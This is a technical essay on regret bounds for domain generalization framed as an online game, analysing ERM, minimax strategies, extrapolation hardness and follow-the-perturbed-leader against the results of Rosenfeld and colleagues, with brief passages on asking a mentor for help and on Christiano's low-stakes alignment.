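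In their model, the learner can ask a mentor for help, such as a doctor who supervises a diagnostic system. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout minus the learner's. Total regret has to go to zero, whereas ordinary online learning requires only average regret to do so. The learner never observes the chances of catastrophe, so it has to assume that what the mentor did for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input.

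Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner whose rate of asking falls to zero can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even when the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in ordinary online learning, their algorithm's total regret and rate of asking both go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also has the learner ask for help in unfamiliar situations, and gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

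Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that developers retrain during deployment. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. He argues that a shift in the inputs is then tolerable, because retraining will correct any bad behaviour before the damage adds up.

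His formal version has two quantities that the domain generalization game lacks. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can change the expected value of the outcome. The second, k, is the delay, in decisions, before training on a decision's data can affect the system. The goal is a total value within order ρk√T of what an aligned system (roughly, one that acts as its developers intend) would achieve. If T is a million decisions and k is 100, then ρk√T is 100,000ρ. Ignoring constants, the bound is therefore useful only if each decision puts far less than a hundred-thousandth of the total value at risk.

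Delayed feedback can also increase regret in the domain generalization game. If A arrives every round but the learner has to make 20 predictions before it sees any feedback, FTL stays at 0 for 20 rounds and its regret is 10 instead of 0.5.

Christiano also avoids the problem of the learner's influence on later rounds by defining the value of a decision to include all its later effects, assuming that every later decision is aligned. The shortfalls of the individual decisions then add up to the whole gap between the actual system and an aligned one. He acknowledges that nobody can compute these values exactly. He also notes that the proof of a √T bound requires convex losses, which neural networks do not have, but he expects similar behaviour from them on heuristic grounds. He treats catastrophes as a separate problem, which he did not yet know how to formulate.

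### What sampling error adds

In step 4, the learner sees the exact risk function. For the tumour detector, this would require unlimited labelled slides from every new hospital. In *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) describe the game as a variant that restricts unseen domains to combinations of the training domains. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Gouk and Hospedales also objected that the game assumes unlimited data from each domain, but the 2024 revision drops this objection.

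Both assumptions make the game easier for the learner. So if regret must grow at a certain rate in this game, it must grow at least that fast when the learner has less data or faces a stronger adversary. A proof that some learner achieves a certain rate does not carry over as easily to those harder settings.

The two-domain example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the learner gets n labels from each round's domain and predicts the mean of all the labels so far. Before round t it has n(t − 1) labels. If each has variance v, the sampling error in the mean adds v / (2n(t − 1)) to the expected risk in round t. Over T rounds, this comes to

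v / (2n) × [1 + 1/2 + ... + 1 / (T − 1)],

which is about v / (2n) times the natural logarithm of T. For an equal mixture of A and B, v is 1, so over 10,000 rounds the learner pays about 4.9 extra with one label per round and 0.05 with a hundred. If every domain is purely A or purely B, v is 0 and a single label is as good as unlimited data.

This calculation assumes an oblivious adversary, which fixes the domains in advance. An adaptive adversary knows the learner's prediction, so it can see the direction of the sampling error and choose the domain on the opposite side.

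Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2022), in *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, study a general game of this kind. The adversary picks a distribution in each round, and the learner sees only a sample from it. When the expected losses are smooth and strongly convex, they show that a suitable algorithm has expected regret of order

(σ² + Σ²) × log T / μ,

plus a term that does not grow with T. Here σ² is the largest variance that sampling causes in the slope of the loss, Σ² is the largest squared change in the true slope from one round to the next, and μ is the minimum curvature. They also prove a matching lower bound. With unlimited data σ² is zero, and the bound still grows as log T, so sampling error raises the constant but leaves the rate alone.

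In the two-domain example, μ is 1 and σ² is at most 1/n. A switch from A to B changes the slope by 2, so Σ² is 4. If the adversary ever makes that switch, the sampling term is at most a quarter of the term for the adversary's moves, even with one label per round. Sampling error matters more when successive domains are nearly alike, because Σ² is then small. Their algorithm is a regularized form of FTL that also uses a guess at the next slope, not plain ERM.

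*Optimistic Online Mirror Descent for Bridging Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) improves the bound for easy sequences. If the learner sees exact losses that change only once, the new bound stays constant as T grows, whereas the earlier bound grows as log T. *Parameter-free Algorithms for the Stochastically Extended Adversarial Model* (2025) continues this work with bounds that depend on the amount of sampling noise and change in the sequence instead of on T.

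When losses are measured on samples, the choice of baseline also matters. The learner commits to b_t before it sees the round's sample, so its expected loss on the sample equals its expected true risk. Chen and colleagues note that the same is true of a baseline predictor chosen independently of the samples. A baseline fitted to the samples has a lower expected loss on them than its expected true risk. For example, with an equal mixture in every round and one label per round, the expected total loss on the T labels is 1/2 lower for their mean than for 0, although 0 has the lowest true risk.

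More data per domain also cannot make up for having seen few domains. When domains are drawn at random and share one labelling rule, Gouk and colleagues show that the expected excess risk of ERM is at most of order 1/√(mn) + 1/√n, where n is the number of domains and m the number of examples from each. With 25 domains and 100 examples from each, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.2, ignoring constants, and unlimited data from those 25 domains would remove only the first.

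## How fast can regret fall when test domains are mixtures?

Suppose the learner and the adversary both play the mixture game as well as possible, with exact risk functions and a known number of rounds T. The regret they end up with is the value of the game:

V_T = min over b_1, max over λ_1, ..., min over b_T, max over λ_T of [f_1(b_1) + ... + f_T(b_T) − min over b of (f_1(b) + ... + f_T(b))].

Here λ_t is the list of weights the adversary picks in round t. The minima and maxima follow the order of play, so each choice can depend on every choice to its left. V_T is the smallest upper bound on regret that a learner can guarantee.

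*Relax and Localize* (Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan, 2012) describes how to find such a value by working backwards from the last round. In each round, the best choice minimizes the current loss plus the worst regret that could still follow. In general this can take far too much computation, but two rounds of the two-domain example are easy to compute.

By symmetry, the learner starts at 0. If A arrives first, the learner's loss is 1/2, and it then predicts some b. If A arrives again, the regret is 1/2 + (1 − b)^2 / 2, because always predicting 1 would have given zero loss. If B arrives instead, the best fixed prediction is 0, with a total loss of 1, so the regret is 1/2 + (1 + b)^2 / 2 − 1. Both regrets equal 0.625 at b = 1/2. The adversary can't increase the regret by mixing A and B here, so V_2 is 0.625.

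### The upper bound for ERM

In round t, follow-the-leader plays the parameters that minimize f_1(b) + ... + f_{t−1}(b), the total risk on the domains seen so far. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that this is ERM. The two match exactly if ERM weights every domain equally, regardless of how much data each one supplies.

The proof that its regret grows only logarithmically is short. Write F_t for the total f_1 + ... + f_t, and b*_t for the parameters that minimize it. The learner plays b_t = b*_{t−1}. Round t adds f_t(b_t) to its loss and raises the baseline from F_{t−1}(b_t) to F_t(b*_t). The regret therefore rises by

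f_t(b_t) + F_{t−1}(b_t) − F_t(b*_t) = F_t(b_t) − F_t(b*_t).

This is the total loss over all t rounds that the learner would have saved if its fit had included the newest domain.

Curvature keeps the saving small. If every risk function has curvature of at least σ_min, then F_t has curvature of at least t × σ_min. The slope of F_t at b_t comes entirely from f_t, since b_t minimizes the other terms. Call this slope G_t (with several parameters, it is the length of the gradient). A parabola that starts with slope G_t and has curvature t × σ_min can fall by at most G_t^2 / (2tσ_min) before it turns upwards, and F_t curves at least as sharply. Adding up the rounds,

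regret of ERM ≤ G_1^2 / (2σ_min) + G_2^2 / (4σ_min) + ... + G_T^2 / (2Tσ_min).

If no slope exceeds G, the sum is at most G^2 / (2σ_min) × (1 + ln T). *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) gives this bound for a minimum curvature of 1. It also notes that solving the full minimization in every round may take too much computation. Replacing each past loss with a quadratic that touches it at the learner's prediction and lies below it elsewhere turns the method into online gradient descent with the same bound. *Online Learning* (2019) notes that exact ERM has the advantage of not requiring the learner to know the curvature.

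Some models can be refitted to all past data with little computation. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) use follow-the-leader to train a model that predicts how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions. The model is linear in its trainable weights, so running sums can replace the stored data, and each update changes only the few weights that the latest observation activates. They use this approach to avoid forgetting earlier tasks, and they prove a logarithmic regret bound under assumptions about the features and their sparsity.

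The bound depends on the curvature of the loss. ERM's regret can grow in proportion to T when losses are linear, and the error rate of a classifier (0-1 loss) has no curvature either.

### ERM when A and B alternate

For squared loss, the upper bound becomes an equality if we use the actual slopes. The curvature is 1 and the slope at b_t is b_t − m_t, where m_t is the mean label in round t, so ERM's regret is the sum over rounds of (b_t − m_t)^2 / (2t).

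If A and B alternate and ERM starts at 0, it predicts 0, 1, 0 and 1/3 in the first four rounds, while the labels are +1, −1, +1 and −1. These rounds add 0.5, 1, 0.17 and 0.22 to the regret.

| Rounds | Regret | Regret per round | ERM's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 0.036 | 0.54 |

The average loss settles near 0.5, the loss per round of the best fixed prediction. The first two rounds account for 1.5 of the 3.55.

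No other sequence gives ERM more regret in this example, whatever the number of rounds. Its regret is a sum of squares, so the adversary does at least as well with pure domains as with mixtures. For pure domains and at least two rounds, the sum works out to

1 + (1/2) × [1 + 1/2 + ... + 1 / (T − 1)],

minus a penalty for every round from the second onwards after which A and B have not arrived equally often. Alternating them keeps all of these penalties as small as possible.

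The steepest slope in the example is 2, which occurs when the learner predicts 1 and B arrives. With G = 2 in every round, the general upper bound is 10.4 after 100 rounds, about three times the true worst case.

### The lower bound for every learner

Unlike in ordinary online learning, the learner in this game knows the list of domains and knows that the adversary can only mix them. ERM ignores this information, so one might expect a method that uses it to beat ERM's logarithmic rate.

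Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that none can. Suppose every domain's risk has curvature between σ_min and σ_max. Let g be the slope that the adversary can always force:

g = min over b of [max over λ of the slope at b of the mixture's risk].

Wherever the learner goes, some mixture has a risk that slopes by at least g there. Their first theorem states that

V_T > g^2 σ_min / (16 σ_max^2) × log T.

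The proof shows that, after any history and for any choice b_t, the adversary can add at least g^2 σ_min / (16 t σ_max^2) to the regret in round t. Summing these terms over the rounds gives a lower bound on regret that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

To see where the increment comes from, let b* minimize the total loss of the first t − 1 rounds, and let z be any other allowed parameters. The total loss of z on those rounds exceeds that of b* by at most (t − 1)σ_max / 2 × |z − b*|^2, because the curvature is limited. The baseline after round t is at most the total loss of z, so the regret rises by at least

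f_t(b_t) − f_t(z) − (t − 1)σ_max / 2 × |z − b*|^2.

The adversary chooses a mixture and a comparison point z to make this large. Its choice depends on how far the learner is from b*.

1. **The learner is far from b***, with |b_t − b*|^2 at least g^2 / (8tσ_max^2). The adversary plays the average of all its earlier mixtures. That average is itself a mixture, and b* minimizes its risk. Taking z = b* removes the last term, and curvature makes the learner's loss exceed that of b* by at least σ_min / 2 × |b_t − b*|^2, which is the increment we need.
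2. **The learner is close to b***. The adversary plays a mixture whose slope at b_t is at least g. If b* already does better than b_t on this mixture by the required amount, then z = b* works again. Otherwise, z is a point slightly downhill from b*, at a distance of 1 / (2tσ_max) times the slope. Moving there lowers the loss on the new domain by an amount of order 1/t. It also raises the loss on the old ones by an amount of order 1/t, but the saving is larger, and enough remains to cover the increment.

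A learner that stays at b*, as ERM does, is therefore vulnerable to a new domain that shifts the best fit. If it moves away from b* to guard against this, the adversary can repeat the old average, in which case staying would have been better.

The second case has a small gap. The point z must lie in the learner's parameter set, because the baseline is the best predictor in that set and a point outside it might have a lower loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the set contains the minimizer for every mixture. It therefore contains b*, but it may not contain a point a short step away, and their proof does not check this. The two-domain example avoids the problem because the step stays between −1 and 1 if the adversary plays whichever of A and B is further from the prediction. In general, it is enough for the set to include a margin around the minimizers. If no slope exceeds G, that margin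 can be G / (2σ_max).

In the two-domain example, the largest slope the adversary can force is smallest when the learner predicts 0, where A and B both have a slope of size 1. So g is 1, and the lower bound after 100 rounds is 0.29. The upper bound is 10.4, which is 36 times as large. The theorem establishes the rate, but it gives little indication of how much regret to expect from 100 hospitals.

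### Why the number of domains drops out

Neither bound contains E, the number of domains. The upper bound depends on how steep the risks are at the learner's predictions, and the lower bound depends on how steep the adversary can guarantee they are. Adding a mixture of existing domains gives the adversary no new moves, so it cannot change the value of the game. The value can change a lot if the new domain has a very different best predictor, even if there were only two domains before.

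For squared loss with no inputs, the slope at b is the distance from b to the domain's mean label, so g is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every domain's mean label. If the labels in the two-domain example were +1/2 and −1/2 instead of +1 and −1, g would be 1/2 and the value of the game would be a quarter of what it was. If all the domains share one best predictor, g is zero and a learner that knows the domains can avoid regret. ERM, which does not use the list of domains, then has regret only in the first round.

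The number of domains can matter little, as in a game that Koolen, Malek and Bartlett solve in *Efficient Minimax Strategies for Square Loss Games*. We can read it as a game with K domains, where every example from domain k has label k. The learner gives a probability for each label, and its loss is half the squared distance between its list of probabilities and the list with 1 for the true label and 0 elsewhere. By their formulas, the value over 100 rounds is 0.89 for two domains, 1.60 for ten and 1.77 for a thousand. The value is proportional to 1 − 1/K, which equals g^2 in this game. Going from ten domains to a thousand raises it by only 11%, because with ten the labels are already almost as spread out as they can be.

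### Is ERM minimax-optimal?

Rosenfeld and colleagues call ERM "provably minimax-optimal for interpolation". This is correct for the rate, since ERM's regret grows as log T and no learner can guarantee a slower rate when g is above zero. Their claim that no method can improve on ERM over any time horizon without further assumptions is too strong. In the two-round game, ERM moves to 1 after seeing A, and its regret is 1.5 if B comes next. The learner that moves only to 1/2 never has regret above 0.625.

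*The Minimax Strategy for Gaussian Density Estimation* (Takimoto and Warmuth, 2000) solves this kind of game exactly for any number of rounds. In one dimension, the learner predicts a number b, the adversary picks any x within a fixed distance of 0, and the loss is (b − x)^2 / 2. When that distance is 1, x corresponds to the mean label in the two-domain example, and the regret is the same.

The optimal learner multiplies the sum of the earlier mean labels by a weight γ_t. The weights come from a recursion that starts at the last round:

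γ_T = 1/T, and γ_{t−1} = γ_t + γ_t^2.

ERM's weight would be 1 / (t − 1), so the optimal learner's predictions are always closer to 0 than ERM's. In a game of 100 rounds, the optimal learner predicts 0.20 after seeing A once and 0.97 after seeing A 50 times. The value of the game is half the sum of the weights, or approximately (ln T − ln ln T) / 2 for large T.

| Rounds | ERM's worst regret | Value of the game |
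|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.16 | 5.71 |

ERM's worst regret is about (ln T) / 2 + 1.25, so in this example even its coefficient on the logarithm is the best possible. The ratio between the two columns tends to 1 slowly and is still 1.4 after a million rounds. For any realistic number of hospitals, ERM's worst regret is at least about twice the optimum.

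Restricting the adversary to pure domains would not help the learner. Takimoto and Warmuth show that two opposite points, here A and B, are enough to force the full value.

The optimal learner has lower worst-case regret than ERM but higher regret on easy sequences. Its regret is the same for every sequence of As and Bs, so over 100 rounds it is 1.77 even if A arrives every time. ERM's regret on that sequence is only 0.5. Someone who expects most new hospitals to resemble the old ones may well prefer ERM.

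The optimal learner also has to know T in advance, as do Koolen and colleagues' strategies. A simpler rule, from *The Last-Step Minimax Algorithm* (Takimoto and Warmuth, 2000), treats every round as if it were the last. In the two-domain example, this means dividing the sum of the earlier mean labels by t instead of t − 1, as if the learner had seen one extra label of 0 at the start. Its regret is at most (1 + ln T) / 2, or 2.80 after 100 rounds, which is better than ERM's worst case. Adding more imaginary labels does not close the remaining gap to the optimal learner, because Takimoto and Warmuth prove that for any fixed number of them, even one chosen using T, the worst-case regret is at least (ln T) / 2 minus a constant.

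ERM is exactly optimal when the adversary can play any strongly convex function whose slope at the learner's prediction is at most G. *Optimal Strategies and Minimax Lower Bounds for Online Convex Games*, by Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues, shows that the value of this game is the sum of G^2 / (2tσ_min) over rounds t, which equals ERM's upper bound. Because the limit on the adversary moves with the learner's prediction, moving more cautiously than ERM no longer helps. For example, with squared loss, G = 1 and a first label of 1, a learner that moves only to 1/2 can face a next label of 1.5, which gives a regret of 0.94 after two rounds. ERM moves to 1, and its regret is 0.75 whether the next label is 0 or 2.

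The learner knows the number of rounds, T, in both games, so Abernethy and colleagues attribute the missing ln ln T term to Takimoto and Warmuth's limit on the labels rather than to knowledge of T.

Their result also requires the learner to stay within 2G / σ_min of the running minimizer. Otherwise, with G = 1 and curvature 1, the learner could alternate between predicting 0 and 5. The adversary would have to place each label within 1 of the prediction, so the learner would lose at most 0.5 per round, while any fixed prediction would lose at least 1.125 on average. The regret would be negative whatever the adversary did. In domain generalization the domains are fixed, so the learner cannot do this. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite the exact value for the broader game, but their own adversary is weaker, which is why ERM can match that value in rate without being exactly optimal.

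### What one more domain adds

The increments in these proofs give a corollary for a single round. After the learner has seen t domains, the adversary can always choose a next domain that adds regret of order at least 1/t, and with ERM the added regret is at most of that order. Rosenfeld and colleagues present this as the first tight bound, to their knowledge, for single-round domain generalization.

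This result does not bound the risk at the next hospital. In the earlier example where B arrives after 99 As, ERM's regret rises by only 0.02 although its risk on B is 2. After a million As, the regret would rise by only 0.000002 with the same risk on B.

The added regret is small because the baseline must fit all t + 1 domains with one predictor, and a single new domain barely changes that predictor. Excess risk compares the learner with a specialist that only has to fit the new domain, so it need not fall at all. In the two-domain example, whatever the learner predicts, its excess risk is at least 1/2 on at least one of A and B, no matter how many domains it has already seen.

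## What happens when test domains lie beyond the mixtures?

When weights can fall to −α, the adversary's combination of domains may give some examples a negative probability, as it did in the two-domain example. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the extrapolation game in terms of risks, so the learner incurs the combined risk f_t(b_t) even if no population has that risk.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* with inputs that have two yes-or-no features. The first feature is present in 40% or 60% of a domain's inputs and the second in 10% or 90%, with one training domain for each of the four combinations. With α = 0.5, the adversary can put a weight of 2.5 on the domain with the two lower rates and −0.5 on each of the others. The first feature's rate then becomes 20%, which is a reasonable extrapolation,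 but the second's becomes −70%, which is impossible.

In the two-domain example, any combination of A and B still has a risk of (b − m)^2 / 2 plus a constant, but m now runs from −(1 + 2α) to 1 + 2α. With α = 0.5, that is −2 to 2. If the learner may also predict anything from −2 to 2, this is the mixture game with every distance doubled, so every regret is four times as large. ERM's worst regret over 100 rounds rises from 3.55 to 14.2, but it still grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

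A and B are unusual because their risks have the same curvature. Suppose the learner predicts bx from an input x, with loss (bx − y)^2 / 2. The curvature of a domain's risk is then the mean of x^2. If the curvature is 1 for one hospital's scanner and 4 for another's, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give a combined curvature of 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5. The combined risk therefore bends downwards, and the proof of ERM's logarithmic regret no longer applies.

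### An adversary that sees the current prediction

By Rosenfeld and colleagues' second theorem, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret in this game. Their construction works for any α above zero. With α = 1, the two domains have risks L_1(b) = b^2 and L_2(b) = b^4 + b^2 / 2, both strongly convex. The adversary looks at the learner's prediction and picks one of two moves.

| Learner's prediction | Adversary's move | Learner's loss | Loss at b = 0 | Loss at b = 2 |
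|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly between −1 and 1 | 2L_1 − L_2 = 1.5b^2 − b^4 | At least 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Anything else | L_1 = b^2 | At least 1 | 0 | 4 |

If the adversary makes the second move in n of the T rounds, the learner's total loss is at least n. Always predicting 0 would have lost nothing, so the regret is at least n. Always predicting 2 would have lost 4n − 10(T − n), so the regret is also at least 10T − 13n. The learner does best when these two bounds are equal, at n = 5T/7. Its regret is therefore at least 5T/7, or about 0.71 per round.

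Randomizing does not help here, because the adversary moves after seeing the number the learner drew. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore turn to an oblivious adversary, which fixes the whole sequence in advance.

That change doesn't help a deterministic learner, because anyone who knows its algorithm can work out its predictions beforehand and write down a sequence that hurts it. ERM is deterministic, so it fails too. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, prove a similar result for general non-convex losses by centring a bump in the loss on each point the learner is about to play.

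Guarantees for a randomized learner do not require an oblivious adversary. Suggala and Netrapalli show that their guarantee for fixed sequences also holds against an adversary that sees all the learner's past predictions, provided the learner draws fresh randomness in every round. The harm comes from letting the adversary see the current draw before it chooses. A fraudster who can test a deployed detector before choosing an attack has this advantage, unlike a hospital that joins a network for unrelated reasons.

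### Why a fixed sequence can still be computationally hard

The third theorem concerns computing time, and its proof turns a problem about graphs into an extrapolation game. A stable set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite Håstad's result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the size of the largest stable set in a graph with V vertices to within a factor slightly below √V.

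A formula by Motzkin and Straus, which de Klerk, Laurent and Sun (2013), in *An alternative proof of a PTAS for fixed-degree polynomial optimization*, also use, connects this size to a minimization. Give each vertex i a weight b_i of at least 0, with the weights summing to 1. If γ is the size of the largest stable set, then

1/γ = min over b of [the sum of b_i^2 over all vertices + the sum of 2 b_i b_j over all edges].

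In a path with three vertices, the middle vertex, 2, has an edge to each end, so the bracket is b_1^2 + b_2^2 + b_3^2 + 2b_1 b_2 + 2b_2 b_3. Since the weights sum to 1, this equals 1 − 2b_1 b_3, which reaches its minimum of 1/2 when b_1 and b_3 are both 1/2. So γ is 2, and the largest stable set consists of the two ends.

This function is not convex, but it is an extrapolation of two strongly convex risks. With α = 1, these are

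L_1(b) = [3(b_1^2 + b_2^2 + b_3^2) + 2b_1 b_2 + 2b_2 b_3] / 2 and L_2(b) = 2(b_1^2 + b_2^2 + b_3^2).

The adversary plays 2L_1 − L_2 in every round, and the squared terms partly cancel, leaving the function from the formula. The same construction works for any graph and any α > 0.

The learner can know from the start exactly which function is coming, but it cannot minimize that function quickly. If its per-round regret falls below 1/V, which is at most 1/γ, its average loss lies between 1/γ and 2/γ, which determines γ within a factor of 2. For the path, a per-round regret of 1/3 would mean an average loss of 5/6, which puts γ between 1.2 and 2.4, so γ must be 2. A polynomial-time learner that achieved regret this low on large graphs would contradict Håstad's result unless P = NP.

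The proof needs per-round regret to fall below 1/V within a number of rounds that is polynomial in V. Rosenfeld and colleagues treat this as part of the definition of sublinear regret, but sublinear regret doesn't guarantee it. In this game, a learner could check one set of vertices per round for 2^V rounds and then play the best one forever. Each round would take polynomial time, and regret would stop growing after round 2^V, so it would be sublinear in T. But for a graph with 100 vertices, the search would take about 10^30 rounds.

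The problem's difficulty also depends on the required accuracy. De Klerk and colleagues study a method that evaluates a quadratic function at every b whose entries are multiples of 1/r and keeps the best. Its error is at most 1/r of the function's range, and the range here is below 1. With r = 10, the learner gets its per-round regret down to 0.1 by checking 66 points for the path and about 4 × 10^13 for a graph with 100 vertices. The larger count is impractical, but the number of points is polynomial in V because r is fixed. The problem becomes hard when the accuracy has to improve as the graph grows. In the terms of *Approximating the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2018), the problem has an approximation scheme that takes polynomial time for each fixed accuracy but, unless P = NP, none whose time is also polynomial in 1/error.

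Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the result as an exponential gap in computation between interpolation and extrapolation. ERM on mixtures is a convex minimization, which can usually be solved in polynomial time, so there is a gap if P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial time for extrapolation. It still allows a running time such as V^(log V), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Proving an exponential gap would require a stronger assumption about NP-hard problems. The gap also concerns how computation grows with the number of parameters, since the construction has only two domains however large the graph is.

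### Regret of order √T even with unlimited computation

Their fourth theorem is a lower bound on regret, which must grow at least as fast as √T against an oblivious adversary, even if minimization takes no computation. The printed proof starts from a known lower bound for prediction with expert advice, where a learner combines the forecasts of several experts. It builds the domains' risks out of the experts' forecasts for the current round, so the risks change from round to round, whereas the game fixes them at the start.

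The bound itself is correct, and three fixed domains are enough to show it. Let the learner predict b between −1 and 1, let α be 1, and let the risks be

L_1(b) = (b − 1/4)^2 / 2, L_2(b) = (b + 1/4)^2 / 2 and L_3(b) = b^2.

Weights of 2, 0 and −1 give 2L_1 − L_3 = −b/2 + 1/16, and weights of 0, 2 and −1 give 2L_2 − L_3 = b/2 + 1/16. The curvature cancels in both cases, leaving two straight lines in b with opposite slopes.

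Before the game starts, the adversary flips a fair coin for each round to choose between the two lines. Whatever the learner predicts, its expected loss is 1/16 per round, because it cannot know the flip. The best fixed prediction in hindsight is 1 or −1, depending on which side came up more often, and it gains half the difference between heads and tails. That difference averages about √(2T/π), so the expected regret is about

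√(T / (2π)),

which is 4.0 after 100 rounds, 40 after 10,000 and 399 after a million. Since this is an average over coin sequences, at least one fixed sequence is as bad for any given learner. For smaller α, the adversary can do the same if the third domain's curvature is (1 + α)/α times that of the others.

The difference between log T and √T regret can be large in practice when each round requires a new test domain, such as a hospital, although Rosenfeld and colleagues consider it not too large. Cutting per-round regret to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds at the square-root rate, but only a little over ten times as many at the logarithmic rate.

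The example also separates statistical difficulty from computational difficulty. The two lines are convex, so online gradient descent easily achieves regret of order √T on them.

### Follow-the-perturbed-leader

ERM's regret on the same lines can be much larger than √T. Suppose the first round has slope +1/4, which the adversary gets by mixing the two moves, and later rounds alternate between slopes of −1/2 and +1/2. The total slope then alternates between 1/4 and −1/4, so ERM jumps between −1 and 1 and picks the end with the higher loss in every round after the first. Its regret after 100 rounds is 49.75.

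Follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL) steadies the learner with noise. In each round it

1. draws a random vector σ whose entries come independently from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η;
2. plays the parameters that minimize f_1(b) + ... + f_{t−1}(b) − σ · b.

The second step is ERM with a random linear term added. In the alternating example with η = 0.1, the noise has a mean of 10, so the term −σb almost always outweighs a total slope of 1/4. The learner predicts 1 in nearly every round, and its expected regret after 100 rounds is 1.2. This sequence suits FTPL, whereas with the coin flips every learner has a regret of 4.0 on average.

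Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, explain why a linear term works even when the losses have many valleys. With one parameter, more noise can only push the minimizer upwards. If no loss has a slope steeper than G, raising the noise by 2G pushes the predictions for this round and the next at least as high as the higher of the two was before. An exponential distribution changes little under such a shift when η is small, and the parameter lies in an interval of length D. So the two predictions differ by at most 2ηGD on average. Each unit of movement costs at most G, and the noise itself costs at most D/η over the whole game, which gives

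expected regret ≤ 2ηG^2 DT + D/η.

Setting η proportional to 1/√T balances the two terms and makes the bound proportional to √T. For the lines above, G is 1/2, D is 2 and η is 0.1, so the bound after 100 rounds is 10 + 20 = 30, which is about seven times the lower bound.

For predictors with several parameters, Agarwal and colleagues could prove only a bound of order T^(2/3). Suggala and Netrapalli improved it to √T, with a factor of d^(3/2) for d parameters. Two predictors' losses can differ by at most an amount proportional to d in any round, which already gives a bound proportional to dT over T rounds. Ignoring constants, Suggala and Netrapalli's bound is tighter than this only once T exceeds d, which for a network with a million weights means more than a million test domains.

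Both papers assume an optimization oracle, a subroutine that returns a near-minimizer of the total loss plus a linear term. Suggala and Netrapalli defend this assumption by noting that gradient methods seem to find near-optimal solutions for deep networks reasonably fast. But the oracle's error in minimizing the total can be added to the regret in every round, so it has to shrink like 1/√T. After 10,000 rounds, the learner would have to minimize a sum of 10,000 losses to within about 0.01. The stable-set reduction also implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time oracle works for all extrapolation games.

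Rosenfeld and colleagues call a noisy variant of ERM minimax-optimal for extrapolation. This claim is about how regret grows with T. It assumes that the adversary cannot see the current draw, and it does not count the computation needed for the learner's hard minimizations. They also write that ERM "remains minimax optimal" for extrapolation, but the alternating sequence shows that this is wrong for ERM without noise.

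They also conclude that proper regularization is essential for generalizing to new domains, and cite experiments by Sagawa and colleagues as support. The theorem justifies regularizing with random linear noise, rather than with the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this penalty cannot guarantee sublinear regret for non-convex losses. Their example is a predictor that outputs max(wx, 0). When wx is negative, the output is 0 whether w is large or tiny, so shrinking w towards zero does not soften the jump between positive and negative w.

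### When the logarithmic rate returns

How much extrapolation can ERM tolerate? Suppose every domain's risk has curvature between σ_min and σ_max, and let N be the total size of the adversary's negative weights. The positive weights then sum to 1 + N. The combined curvature is lowest when all the positive weight is on domains with curvature σ_min and all the negative weight is on domains with curvature σ_max, so it is at least

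(1 + N)σ_min − Nσ_max = σ_min − N(σ_max − σ_min).

At least one weight must be positive, so N is at most (E − 1)α. Every combined risk is therefore strongly convex if

(E − 1)α(σ_max − σ_min) < σ_min.

ERM's regret is then at most G^2 (1 + ln T) / (2σ), where σ is the remaining curvature and G bounds the slopes of the combined risks. The computational difficulty and the √T term both disappear.

For five hospitals with curvatures between 1 and 1.5, the condition holds for any α below 0.5. At α = 0.25, the remaining curvature is at least 0.5, which doubles the regret bound even if G does not increase. If all the curvatures are equal, as in the two-domain example, the condition holds for every α. A small α alone gives no protection, because the constructions above work for any positive α if the domains' curvatures differ enough.

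Unlike in the mixture game, the number of domains matters here, because each extra domain can carry another negative weight. The condition is conservative, though. In the coin-flip example, the combined curvature is 1 plus the weight on the third domain, so it stays positive for any α below 1, can reach zero at α = 1 and can be negative beyond that. The general condition guarantees only α below 0.5, because it allows for two domains with high curvature and this example has one.

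Krueger and colleagues left open when a combination of convex risks is convex. Besides the curvature condition, it is sufficient that the loss is convex in b on every example and the adversary's combination is a valid probability distribution. The combined risk is then an average of convex losses, so it is convex. If the loss is also strongly convex on every example, the combined risk is strongly convex too.

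The negative probabilities therefore matter, because all the constructions above depend on them. Rosenfeld and colleagues give a regression task that produces the two risks in their second theorem. When α = 1, the harmful combination gives one of the task's examples a probability of −2/3, which is how always predicting 2 can have a "loss" of −10 under squared error. In the stable-set reduction, linear regression with every label equal to 0 can produce both risks. But for the path, no population can match their combination, because the mean of (x_1 − x_2 + x_3)^2 over its inputs would have to be −1.

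### Is reweighting the right model of extrapolation?

Rosenfeld and colleagues think reweighting the training domains probably leaves out something important about real shifts, because ERM is optimal in theory for both games but often fails on new domains in practice. They still consider reweighting suitable for some problems where the mix of subpopulations changes.

This argument is weaker than it looks because a learner can have optimal regret under reweighting and still have poor accuracy on the next domain, for example when domain B arrives after domain A has appeared 99 times.

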